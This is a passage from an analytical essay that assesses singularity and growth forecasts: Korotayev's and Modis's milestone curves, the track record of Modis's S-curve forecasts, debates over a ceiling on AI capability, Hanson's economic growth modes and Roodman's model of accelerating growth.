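where t is the year. In 1829 the formula gives about one milestone per century, and in the year 29 about one per thousand years. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential although an exponential never reaches infinity, and that Kurzweil's book explains the hyperbola correctly a few pages after the chart without connecting the two.

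Panov had compiled a separate series of milestones, from the origin of life to the information revolution. The curve Korotayev fitted to it reaches infinity in 2027. Korotayev reads both dates as marking an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow over the long term, rather than a moment when it becomes infinite. He sees no reason to expect the enormous acceleration that Kurzweil predicts. His conclusion is close to that of Modis, although the curve he used does not include a slowdown.

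He has a precedent in world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster published a very similar equation for population, whose value also became infinite in the 2020s. *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity* notes that population stopped growing hyperbolically in the 1960s, decades before that date. The precedent shows how such a trend can end, but the causes of slower population growth need not apply to technology.

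LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, wrote down a curve that behaves in this way. If y is the share of all possible development that has already happened and k is a constant, then

dy/dt = k[y(1 − y)]²

While y is small this is nearly the hyperbola dy/dt = ky², but growth slows after the halfway point and y never exceeds 1.

Korotayev's formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because both quantities in it come from the same dates. The gap after a milestone is always part of the time left until 2029, and both shrink from billions of years to decades. Each of the ten most recent gaps took up between 39% and 61% of the time then remaining. Differences of that size are barely visible in the fit, as on Kurzweil's long chart of computing, but they would matter a great deal over the next few decades.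 If the formula held after 1995, it would put milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026.

### How much the list can bear

Modis acknowledged several weaknesses in his timelines. In 2012 he wrote that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. Boyer had sent his events without dates, and Modis supplied them. Modis called the entries in his own list guesses, and the other lists had strongly influenced both his list and Boyer's. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Agreement between the lists is therefore less impressive than it looks, because Modis dated some of them himself and most repeat the same textbook events.

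The dates have also changed. The 2012 version dates the domestication of fire to 325,000 years before 2000 and the invention of agriculture to 19,200. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dates fire to 700,000 years before 2000 and agriculture, now combined with the first cities, to 10,070.

Modis replies that early dates hardly affect the result. The bell curve departs from the exponential only after about the fall of Rome, so he could drop every milestone before humans and get nearly the same fit. This also answers the complaint that the Big Bang and the Internet don't belong on one list. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, separates cosmic history from Earth's because development in the universe slowed down after the Big Bang, while development on Earth sped up. But if the early milestones hardly matter, the billions of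 years in the chart add little to the forecast, which rests on about six points since the Renaissance.

Another problem is that Modis took one milestone from each time bucket, and the buckets grow longer in proportion to their distance from the present. With 302 events spread over so few buckets, hardly any would be empty, so the procedure will tend to produce milestones that crowd together towards the present even if important events were spread much more evenly.

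The rest of Modis's analysis depends on the assumption that all milestones are equally important. He calculated the change each milestone brought from the time until the next one, rather than measuring it, so the vertical axis of his chart contains no information beyond the dates. By his formula, DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy together brought about 180 times as much change as the invention of agriculture, because the next milestone came after 45 years instead of 8,200. A historian who thought agriculture was the greater change could not correct this figure without giving up the method.

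Modis raised the most damaging objection himself, in an afterthought to the 2012 chapter. People know more about recent events than distant ones, and fewer events stand out the further back they look. He conceded that this "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was. If this bias explains the pattern, a list drawn up in any century would seem to show a singularity coming soon after its author's own time.

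Modis (2025) replied in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* that the very greatest milestones should survive in memory, and that the few centuries since the Renaissance are too short for anyone to have forgotten one. The second reply is reasonable for inventions as important as the steam engine, but the bigger worry is that people too readily count recent events as milestones. Modis put the Internet on the list when there had been only five years to judge its importance, compared with more than five centuries for the printing press.

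### Whether AI counts

Until 2022, Modis held that nothing since 1995 had matched the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He now counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, 28 years after the previous one. His logistic curve had predicted a gap of 38 years, and the exponential curve 14. The exponential still did far worse overall, because it predicted an unlimited number of milestones by 2021. But 28 years is the shortest gap on the list, and Modis had claimed in 2002 that the gaps were about to lengthen.

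Modis repeated the fit with 14 human milestones, from fire to AI, and again found a peak in the present. It lies at about 13.7, where the Internet is milestone 13 and AI is 14. In 2002 the peak was slightly before the Internet, so one new milestone has moved it forward by about 0.8 of a milestone. Another milestone soon after AI could move it again. The expected size of AI's contribution has also changed. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (Modis, 2023) put it somewhat below that of the Internet, while the 2025 paper puts it slightly above.

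The decision to include AI was largely Modis's own. Three of the four main lists in his new data set of 128 events come from the original study, so they could not have included the AI of 2023. The fourth is a set of 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which Modis checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. Two laureates and two other scientists are named as contributors, and each saw the list and suggested one or two additions. AI must have come from ChatGPT, these suggestions or Modis himself. In the 2026 version, AI shares a milestone with big data and social media, although in 2012 he had used Facebook as an example of something people overrate because it is recent.

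Scientists who have already seen a list are poor judges of whether it is complete. A fairer test would ask historians who don't know the theory to choose and date the milestones, under rules fixed in advance. Modis has one such rule, which dates a milestone from when society began to feel its effects. That rule makes 2023 a defensible date for AI but doesn't settle whether AI is as important as the printing press.

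His formula can't settle it either, because it measures AI's contribution by how long the next milestone takes to arrive. Modis expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052, perhaps a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. This would give AI a change of about 0.035. If the next milestone came in 2030, the figure would be 1/7, or 0.14, four times the value his curve gives. Counting the chatbots of 2023 and the more autonomous systems of 2026 as separate milestones would already give a gap of three years and a change of 0.33. Modis would probably put both in one cluster, as he did with the inventions of around 1900, and his curve would still fit. In his latest paper he calls the method a heuristic indicator rather than a precise measure of complexity.

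## Fitted S-curves and the record of Modis's forecasts

Modis applies the rule that growth follows an S-curve to almost everything that grows, including the milestones in his chart. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) estimated that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves to historical data in 22 years. The rule gives him a broader argument against a singularity than the milestones do. He has also used it to forecast quantities that other people measure, so his record can be checked.

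### Every exponential as the start of an S-curve

The rule is that growth under competition is proportional both to how much has already grown and to how much growth remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply faster when there are more of them, until the grass runs short. A rumour spreads at a rate that depends on how many people have heard it and how many have not. Modis concludes that pure exponentials don't occur in nature, and that anything that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve.

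Written with its ceiling M, its steepness α and the date of its midpoint t₀, the logistic curve is

X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the curve is nearly the exponential E = M · e^(α(t − t₀)). Now let p be the share of the ceiling already reached, X/M. Rearranging the formula for X gives e^(α(t − t₀)) = p/(1 − p), so

E = X/(1 − p) and (E − X)/X = p/(1 − p)

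The exponential therefore exceeds the S-curve by p/(1 − p) of the current level. Modis printed a table of this gap in his 2012 chapter. He described the gap as a fraction of the ceiling, but his numbers are fractions of the current level.

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential exceeds S-curve by | Rise still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20-fold |
| 10% | 11% | 10-fold |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7-fold |
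| 25% | 33% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold |

Modis thinks most readers will agree that nobody could confuse the two curves once they differ by 15%. By then the quantity has reached 13% of its ceiling, and he estimates that it will still grow about sevenfold.

In practice the bend is harder to see than this, because nobody observes E. A forecaster has to fit an exponential to the data, and the fitted curve adapts to them. In Modis's own example, cumulative US oil production, an exponential fitted about as well as an S-curve until 1951, when production had reached around 20% of the S-curve's ceiling. The growth rate, α(1 − p), also changes slowly, so something that starts out growing by 10% a year still grows by 8.7% a year at 13% of its ceiling. Few economic or technical series are steady enough to reveal such a small change.

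### Why Modis thinks no trend can run away

Kurzweil often writes of the "knee" of an exponential, the point where it seems to shoot upwards. Because its position depends only on the scale of the chart, Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, redefined the knee as the moment when a growing quantity starts to have a serious effect on society. Using world population, US oil and transistors per processor, he placed that moment at between 3% and 28% of the ceiling. In 2012 he used the same three examples to place it at 7% to 13%, which means a quantity can grow at most 14-fold between its knee and its ceiling.

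If Kurzweil's trends are now at the knees of their curves, as he says, they have little further to go. In 2006 Modis argued that they could grow further by a factor of less than 100. He accepted for the sake of argument that supercomputers would reach 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045, and concluded that they would level off at around 10²⁵, whereas Kurzweil expected them to reach 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

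The weak step in Modis's argument is his claim that nothing can affect society seriously before it has reached a few percent of its ceiling. He supports it by analogy with tree seedlings, which rabbits can eat until the seedlings reach about a tenth of their full height. Computing is a counterexample. Computers were already running payrolls and airline bookings in the late 1960s, and computing per dollar has grown several billion-fold since then. Anyone who applied Modis's rule at the time would have expected it to grow less than another hundredfold.

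The transistor example shows how the rule can mislead. Modis placed the knee at about 3% of the ceiling in 2006 and at about 12.5% in 2012. Both times he put the knee at the present and took the ceiling from other people's guesses about how many more generations of chips engineers could make.

Even if the rule were right, it would limit how far a quantity rises, not how fast. A sevenfold rise in world output per person would bring the average to roughly the present level of the United States. If that happened within a year, most people would call it a singularity in the looser sense. Modis himself writes that a very steep logistic describes explosions better than an exponential does.

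### Whether a chain of S-curves has a ceiling

In a reply printed with Modis's 2012 chapter, Kurzweil complains that Modis attacks a claim he never made, that every exponential continues forever. The complaint has some basis, since Modis admitted in 2006 that he had given up on Kurzweil's book at around page 150. The chapter includes car accidents, AIDS deaths, population and economic output, and Kurzweil answers that none of them is an information technology. He also rejects Internet users and transistors per chip as measures, because the number of people doing anything must level off and transistors are only one in a series of technologies.

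Modis replies that the chain is itself an S-curve, with its own ceiling. In his view S-curves are fractal, meaning that a large one consists of smaller ones, each starting where the last left off. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three waves. Both chains ended, but the number of stable elements and the number of places in Italy worth connecting by rail are finite.

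He also offers a way to locate the ceiling early. In his construction, the small curves get longer until the middle of the large curve, then get shorter.

| Length of a small curve, relative to the longest | Share of the large ceiling reached |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 13% or 87% |
| 0.41 | 20% or 80% |
| 0.70 | 31% or 69% |
| 1.00 | 50% |

Modis imagines a labourer who loads computers into trucks and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. The labourer could infer that the technology is about 87% exhausted, but only if he knew that the longest small curve was already past, because each length appears twice in the table.

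Windows shows how hard that is to know. In 2012 Modis treated Windows XP as the midpoint because it was the longest-lived version, at just over five years. He concluded that Windows was between 69% and 80% exhausted and would stop developing by the late 2020s. Windows 10 then lasted more than six years before Microsoft released its successor. By his own method, the midpoint now falls more than a decade later than he thought.

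Kurzweil's chain of computing technologies gives no better support. Integrated circuits have been the leading technology since about 1970, much longer than relays, vacuum tubes or separate transistors were. In Modis's table, successive technologies last longer during the first half of a large curve.

Kurzweil calls the fractal argument irrelevant but accepts that the chain has a ceiling. He derives the ceiling from the matter and energy needed to store, send and process a bit of information, and puts it trillions of times above the level of 2012. He and Modis agree on the shape of the curve but differ by many powers of ten about its height. The physical limit is only an upper bound. Engineers might run out of workable ideas long before reaching it, and neither writer has data on where that would happen.

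Modis's objection to the double exponential is more useful. He noted in 2006 that Kurzweil finds one only when he divides performance by price, and suggested that both follow S-curves. Suppose performance rises along an S-curve with steepness a and has reached a share p of its ceiling, while price falls towards zero along an S-curve with steepness b and has completed a share q of its fall. The ratio then grows at the rate

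a(1 − p) + bq

Early on, p and q are near zero and the rate is a. If prices fall before performance levels off, the rate climbs towards a + b, which looks like acceleration. The rate drops back once performance nears its ceiling. A century of slightly shrinking doubling times could therefore come from two ordinary S-curves, without any feedback between knowledge and computing.

Chains of S-curves also weaken Modis's case for a lasting slowdown. He expected about a decade of slow growth in Internet use and a lull of about twenty years in chips and operating systems, with new S-curves possible from about 2030. That would be a pause between steps, and a stall would also require the large curve to be near its ceiling.

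### How wrong a fitted ceiling can be

Early data are a poor guide to an S-curve's ceiling, because a curve with a much higher ceiling can look nearly the same at first if it is slightly less steep. The three curves below all start at 1.

| Year | Ceiling 20, steepness 0.20 | Ceiling 40, steepness 0.19 | Ceiling 200, steepness 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
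| 10 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 31.1 |
| 30 | 19.1 | 35.4 | 105 |

For ten years the three curves stay within 6% of each other, although the highest ceiling is ten times the lowest. If the data had errors of 10%, a computer would still return a single best-fitting ceiling, but which one it returned would depend on small chance variations in the measurements.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) estimated the error in fitted S-curves from some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling is off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence (95% according to Modis in 2007). By that stage the quantity can at most double, so the method becomes reliable when little growth is left to forecast. For a curve that has covered only 23% of its range,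 Modis gives an error of up to 75%.

Those margins assume that the quantity follows a single S-curve, and Modis's own work on population shows how much the fitted ceiling can vary if it doesn't. A fit to twentieth-century data gave a ceiling of 9 billion people, while a fit to data since the time of Christ gave 1.75 trillion by the year 2700. The second ceiling is nearly 200 times the first, a difference far too large for a 75% error to explain. It is also inconsistent with Modis's statement that the population had reached 23% of it, which would be 400 billion people. He suggests that further S-curves could follow the present one, and cites a calculation that the Earth could carry a trillion people. If so, the ceiling depends mostly on how far back the forecaster's data go.

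A forecast also depends on which quantity the forecaster fits. In 2007 Modis fitted Microsoft's revenue in two ways. The first treated the company as permanent and fitted its quarterly revenue, which would rise to a plateau. The second treated it as a passing phenomenon and fitted the running total, which implied that quarterly revenue would peak and then fall. He favoured the second and thought that Microsoft's niche might be half full. Its annual revenue has since more than tripled after inflation, to about $280 billion in the 2025 financial year. Modis had allowed for an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it became "a different species", and its move into cloud computing might qualify, although a forecaster can nearly always find such a change after the fact.

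Another problem, which Modis acknowledges, is that fitting programs tend to produce ceilings that are too low. To correct this, he runs several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied that this was within the expected error, which is fair for a single forecast, but chance would not explain it if his forecasts were usually too low.

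### Forecasts and outcomes

Modis's best result in the 2012 chapter is his forecast for AIDS. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of US deaths in the 1990s, when many others expected much worse. The share came close to that figure by 1995 and then fell. His forecasts about technology and the economy have done less well.

| Quantity | Forecast | Latest figures | Result |
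|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users, United States | Ceiling of 72%, already reached | Above 90% | Too low |
| Internet users, European Union | Not much above 67% | Above 90% | Too low |
| Internet users, rest of the world | Ceiling of 33% by about 2022 | About 70% in 2025 | Less than half the outcome |
| Transistors per processor | At most about 8 times the 2012 level by the late 2020s | About 30 times by 2023 | Too low |
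| US output | Growth slows progressively from 2013 | 2.5% a year in 2013–2024, against 1.8% in 2000–2013 | No slowdown yet |
| World population | Ceiling of 9 billion | 8.2 billion in 2025, with a peak of about 10.3 billion projected for the 2080s | Right about the slowdown, ceiling probably too low |

Modis first made his Internet forecast in *The end of the internet rush* (2005), when 68% of Americans, 45% of Europeans and 8% of people elsewhere were online. He wrote that the boom was over and that significant growth outside the rich countries would not come for a couple of decades. By the 2012 chapter, his figures had risen to 67% for the European Union and 18% for the rest of the world, and he repeated that the boom was over.

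Even the 18% was out of date. Asymco's *on the future of the internet and everything* (2014) puts worldwide use at 35% at the end of 2012. Subtracting American and European users leaves about 30% of everyone else already online, close to the ceiling Modis expected them to reach in ten years. The UN's International Telecommunication Union estimates that about 6 billion people, nearly three quarters of the world, used the Internet in 2025.

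Asymco also fitted a logistic curve, but set its ceiling at the whole population. Extending the curve's 2013 growth at the same steepness gives about 80% for 2025, which is somewhat too high but far closer than 33%. An S-curve was a reasonable choice for Internet use, but Modis mistook a temporary shortage of cables, income and schooling for a permanent ceiling.

For transistors, he constrained the curve to level off by the late 2020s rather than estimating the ceiling from the data. He did this because Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore expected about three more doublings. He mentioned that in 1995 Moore had expected five more, but not that chips had since gone through about eight. The Intel processor he cited as evidence for the S-curve had 3.1 billion transistors, so three more doublings would end near 25 billion. Apple put 92 billion on a single chip, the M3 Max, in 2023. That chip includes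 graphics circuits that Intel's did not have, so the comparison exaggerates the growth, but not by enough to make the forecast right. The doubling time over the eleven years between the two chips was about two and a quarter years, only a little longer than Moore's two. Kurzweil was also wrong about this, having expected Moore's law to end before 2020.

Modis's forecast for US output rested on a better fit. Kurzweil had drawn an exponential through the data and cited a correlation close to 1, and Modis rightly answered that a high correlation doesn't show that a curve has the right shape. Measured by chi-square, which he had also used for the milestones, the logistic's misfit was about a third of the exponential's (1,112 against 3,250). The logistic put the economy near its midpoint, after which each year should add less output than the year before. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis,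 the economy instead added about $0.5 trillion a year between 2013 and 2024, in 2017 dollars, compared with about $0.3 trillion a year between 2000 and 2013. The earlier period includes a severe recession, and growth is still slower than in the decades after 1945. Output is also well below the implied ceiling of twice its 2013 level. The logistic fitted past output better but wrongly predicted shrinking annual gains over the next eleven years, though a slowdown could still come.

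The population forecast is the clearest success among the long-range forecasts. Population was already well past the midpoint of its S-curve when Modis fitted the curve, and its growth was slowing for a known reason, falling birth rates. Even so, the United Nations now projects a peak about 14% above his ceiling.

S-curve forecasts did better where growth had already begun to slow and a known process was causing the slowdown. A natural maximum helps, but it isn't enough. The share of people online cannot exceed 100%, yet Modis chose a ceiling far below that. Transistors and output have no comparable maximum that anyone can count, and new inventions keep raising whatever limit they have. Hydraulic fracturing similarly raised the limit for US oil by opening up new deposits. Modis's curve had annual production in permanent decline, but production reached a record in 2024.

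### A ceiling on AI

The importance of a ceiling on AI capability for the takeoff debate would depend mainly on where it lies relative to human ability. If it lies below human level, human-level AI never arrives. If it lies a little above, AI might transform the economy without becoming superintelligent. If it lies far above, the S-curve looks exponential throughout the period in dispute. Vinge made much the same point in a comment printed with Modis's chapter, where he said the critical question is how much computing and software the transition needs and whether progress will reach that level.

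Modis expects demand to set the limit, with people ceasing to want more computing just as drivers stopped asking for faster cars and nobody wants a thinner pocket calculator. The comparison is weak, because a faster car still does only one job, while AI developers have repeatedly turned extra computing into new abilities. A ceiling on hardware also would not directly limit capability, because algorithms improve too. Kurzweil cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a speedup of roughly 1,000 times, and better algorithms for a further 43,000 times or so.

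It isn't clear that AI capability meets the conditions Modis set in 2007 for logistic growth, which are a well-defined "species" that can multiply and a limited niche for it to fill. He thought an S-curve described the Soviet Union better than the United States, because the Soviet population changed little while America kept taking in newcomers. AI is more like his America, since developers keep adding new methods. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by modelling AI development as several logistic waves. That is more realistic, but data from the existing waves cannot show whether another will follow.

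A recent attempt to detect a slowdown in AI progress early went badly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system can complete half the time. It found that this length had grown exponentially since 2019. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, fitted an S-curve to the same data and found that the point of fastest growth had already passed. It also modelled base and reasoning abilities separately, with different rates of improvement, and again found that a slowdown was near. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released proved the forecast wrong. *Position* presented its results as evidence that exponential forecasts were fragile, not as a rigorous forecast. But its own fit proved at least as fragile, as one would expect when an S-curve's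 ceiling is estimated before the halfway point.

The measurements could also produce a false ceiling. A test scored in percent must level off at 100, however capable the systems become. Task length has no maximum, but METR can measure it only with tasks that are long enough. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) called values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best systems had already reached that range. If nobody writes longer tasks, the measured curve will flatten even if the systems keep improving.

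Astral Codex Ten argues that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. Epidemiologists can forecast an epidemic because they can estimate how quickly a disease spreads and how many people are still susceptible. Nobody has a similar count of the abilities AI has left to gain.

Modis adds that a logistic forecast is valid only as long as events are of the same kinds as those in the period it was fitted to. A nuclear war or any other unprecedented event would invalidate the forecast, but powerful new products from competitors would not, because such products also appeared during that period. Machines that do nearly all the research on their own successors would be unprecedented, so a ceiling fitted to the years when people did the research would lose its justification at about the time human-level AI arrived.

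## Economic history and Hanson's growth modes

Machines that did nearly all the research on their own successors would be unprecedented, but Hanson thinks changes just as important have happened before. He estimated in 2008 that farming and industry each sped up the growth of the whole economy at least 60-fold. A growth mode, in his terms, is a long period in which the economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. He uses the earlier changes of mode to estimate how fast the next one might be.

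### Two million years of output

Economists have direct estimates of world output for only a century or two. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, last revised December 2000) uses a much longer series from the economic historian Brad De Long. De Long started from population estimates and inferred output per person from the rate of population growth. This is reasonable for most of history, when people lived near subsistence and extra output mainly fed extra people. Hanson replaced De Long's figures for years before 10,000 BC with two newer estimates, about 10,000 people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 points and measures output by the number of people it could support at subsistence.

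Hanson fitted the series both as a sum of four exponentials and as three exponentials combined using a more flexible formula. Both versions have the same number of adjustable parameters.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Doubling time, blend of three |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

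The average error was 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the blend. The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

Hanson could not find a natural meaning for the mode with the 58-year doubling time. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum of exponentials cannot change speed slowly enough to match the industrial revolution. The blend removes it by letting each transition be sharp or gradual. If x is what the old mode would produce and y what the new one would, their combined output is

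C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. When a is very large, C is simply the larger of x and y, so the economy switches at once when y overtakes x. Small values of a make the transition gradual. To see why, let g₁ and g₂ be the old and new growth rates and t₀ the date when x and y are equal. The growth rate of C is then

g = (1 − w)g₁ + wg₂, where w = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(g₂ − g₁)(t − t₀))]

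The weight of the new mode, *w*, rises from 0 to 1 along a logistic curve, which is less steep when *a* is smaller. Economists call this formula constant elasticity of substitution. When *a* is high, the new way of producing things replaces the old one, and when *a* is low, each makes the other more useful.

Hanson's best fit gave a = 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. At that value, farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three doublings at farming's own pace. For industry, which also improved farming, a was only 0.094. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to make the same rise, or nearly 70 doublings at its own pace, and reaches the midpoint in 2020. In the blend, the 15-year doubling time Hanson observed is therefore a halfway stage in the transition to 6.3 years.

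### From past speed-ups to a doubling in weeks

Hanson assumes that the next growth mode will speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes did. He also counts the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. The largest animals doubled in mass about every 70 million years, and brains doubled relative to body size every 50 million, so the largest brains doubled about every 34 million years. He forecasts the next mode's doubling time by dividing the present one, 6.3 years or about 329 weeks, by each earlier speed-up.

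| Change of mode | Speed-up | Next doubling time if repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | about 150-fold | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | about 250-fold | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | about 140-fold | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate." The precision comes from the blend. The sum of four exponentials fits history almost as well, with an average error only 0.1 percentage points higher, but it contains two smaller speed-ups, one to the unnamed mode and one from it to industry. Its four possible doubling times for the next mode are about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, a range from less than three weeks to four years, while the blend forecasts one or two weeks.

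Hanson's forecast doubling time also changed between drafts. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message to an online mailing list, he gave one month to four years. The May 2000 version gave the figures in the table, and the final abstract puts the doubling time in days, not years. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he forecast a week to a month, based on a 15-year doubling time and a speed-up of between 60 and 250. That calculation actually gives three weeks to three months. Starting from the 6-year doubling time that the blend predicts for the future would give roughly a week to a month.

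The timing is even less certain. Hanson assumes each mode lasts a similar number of doublings. In the blend, output doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. Industry had already exceeded both counts when he wrote, so the projected dates for the next mode, 1976 and 1996, had passed. If industry lasted 16 doublings, as brain growth did, it would end in 2072. When he counted doublings only from when a mode became dominant, the dates became 2067, 2075 and 2120. The 2008 article describes the next change as either overdue or due around 2075.

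Once the change starts, it would be quick. In one of Hanson's illustrations, a new mode first raises growth noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before 2040. He admits that this sounds fantastic, but says an accurate forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

### Why machine workers might start a new mode

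The formula doesn't explain why a mode starts when it does. Hanson suggests that a faster mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or technical level. *Growth Mode Jump Example*, a post on his blog, describes a possible case from prehistory. Isolated groups of early humans tended to lose complex skills over time. Skills could accumulate only when people lived densely enough to copy improvements from other groups.

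A new mode might therefore begin as a small sector that grows very fast inside a slow economy. Hanson points to scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Most fast sectors slow down when the rest of the economy can't keep up. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that total output starts to grow as fast as the sector.

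Few inventions could do this, because each improves only a small part of the economy. Advanced nanotechnology, Hanson's example, would mainly lower the cost of manufacturing equipment, which at the time was less than 10% of US output. Human labour is different because nearly everything depends on it.

Machines have taken over human tasks for centuries without causing explosive growth, and Hanson explains why the next stage might be different. He pictures all tasks as a landscape, with the most human ones on high ground and machines as a rising sea. So far, automating one task has usually raised the value of those machines can't yet do. Cars put saddle makers out of work, but mass production made car design more valuable. If many tasks lie on a plateau at almost the same height, however, a small improvement in machines would automate them all. He expects such a plateau if the first human-level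 machines are emulations, which are computer models of scanned human brains, because an emulation could do nearly every job about as well as the person it copied.

Growth would then accelerate for three reasons. Companies could make workers as fast as they needed them, which Hanson thinks could double or quadruple growth by itself. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. A larger computer industry would improve computers faster.

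These mechanisms make much faster growth plausible, but the two-week doubling time comes from the historical pattern alone. In the 2000 version, Hanson cited formal models in which the doubling time falls to a year or so, or possibly much less.

Hanson thinks the change would work as past growth did, through ordinary labour, investment and trade. He argues separately that it would not take place inside a single AI project.

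### How well the modes have held up

The only past changes from one economic mode to another are the shifts to farming and to industry, since the growth of brains was not economic growth. Two examples cannot show how much speed-ups usually vary, even if those two are similar. Hanson's count also depends on which changes he treats as fundamental, as the unnamed mode of 1730 shows.

The early data are weak too. The evidence for a steady hunting mode consists of the two population estimates that Hanson added and a figure of about 4 million people in 10,000 BC. These three estimates fit a doubling time of between 220,000 and 250,000 years in both intervals, but they are too few to rule out long periods of decline or rapid growth between them. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor."

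The farming figures aren't much better. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traced an influential data set's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Large errors in the population estimates hardly affect the conclusion that growth was far faster in the industrial era than in the farming era, but they matter much more to the claim that growth was steady within each era.

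Recent growth is easier to check. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6% a year, and one of 15 years means 4.7%. According to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), the International Monetary Fund puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. At those rates, output doubles every 20 to 23 years. AI investment is already large enough to support the forecast growth, but total growth remains within its usual range.

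The fairer comparison is with Hanson's curve for the present, because he did not claim that the economy had reached a doubling time of 6.3 years. With his published parameters, that curve gives growth of just under 6% in 2026, nearly twice the forecast. A small part of the gap comes from measurement, because De Long's preferred series adds about 0.7 percentage points a year for new kinds of goods that official statistics largely miss.

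The two versions of the model can also be tested on data that Hanson did not use to fit them.

| Period | Sum of four | Blend of three | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000, fitted to data up to 1900 | 35-fold | 22-fold | 37-fold |
| 2000–2019, fitted to data up to 2000 | 2.4-fold | 2.7-fold | 2-fold, or about 2.3-fold with the allowance for new goods |

Hanson ran the first test himself. He noted that the blend failed mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in about 2060, although it estimated almost the same final growth rate. He still preferred the blend, but the sum has now done better in both periods. In the sum, industry has been growing at its full speed for decades, so there is no reason to expect growth of 11.6% a year without a new mode. The sum also gives a much wider range than the blend for the next doubling time, from under three weeks to four years.

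### Roodman's continuous acceleration

The modes might also be an illusion. If growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, with random fluctuations, historians may have picked out the largest upswings and called them revolutions.

The early curves of this kind described population. In 1960, von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to 2,000 years of estimates, and it projected an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. The same year, the ecologist Edward Deevey plotted a million years of population and found nearly a straight line on scales where a straight line means growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer added a mechanism in which more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. Population stopped following this pattern when richer families began to have fewer children, and its growth rate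 has halved since peaking at 2.1% a year in 1968.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His equation is, informally,

growth rate = s · y^B + δ + random shock

where y is world output, s is a constant, δ stands for steady losses or gains such as wear and tear, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, growth is exponential on average. If B is above 0, it is hyperbolic, and without the other terms output becomes infinite at a date T:

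y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the main part of the growth rate by almost half. Kremer estimated B at 1.22 for population.

Earlier studies usually fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated each point's distance from it as an error. Roodman instead used mathematics from finance in which shocks accumulate, so a plague that delays an invention also delays everything that would have followed from it. This let him calculate how likely each later level of output was, given the one before.

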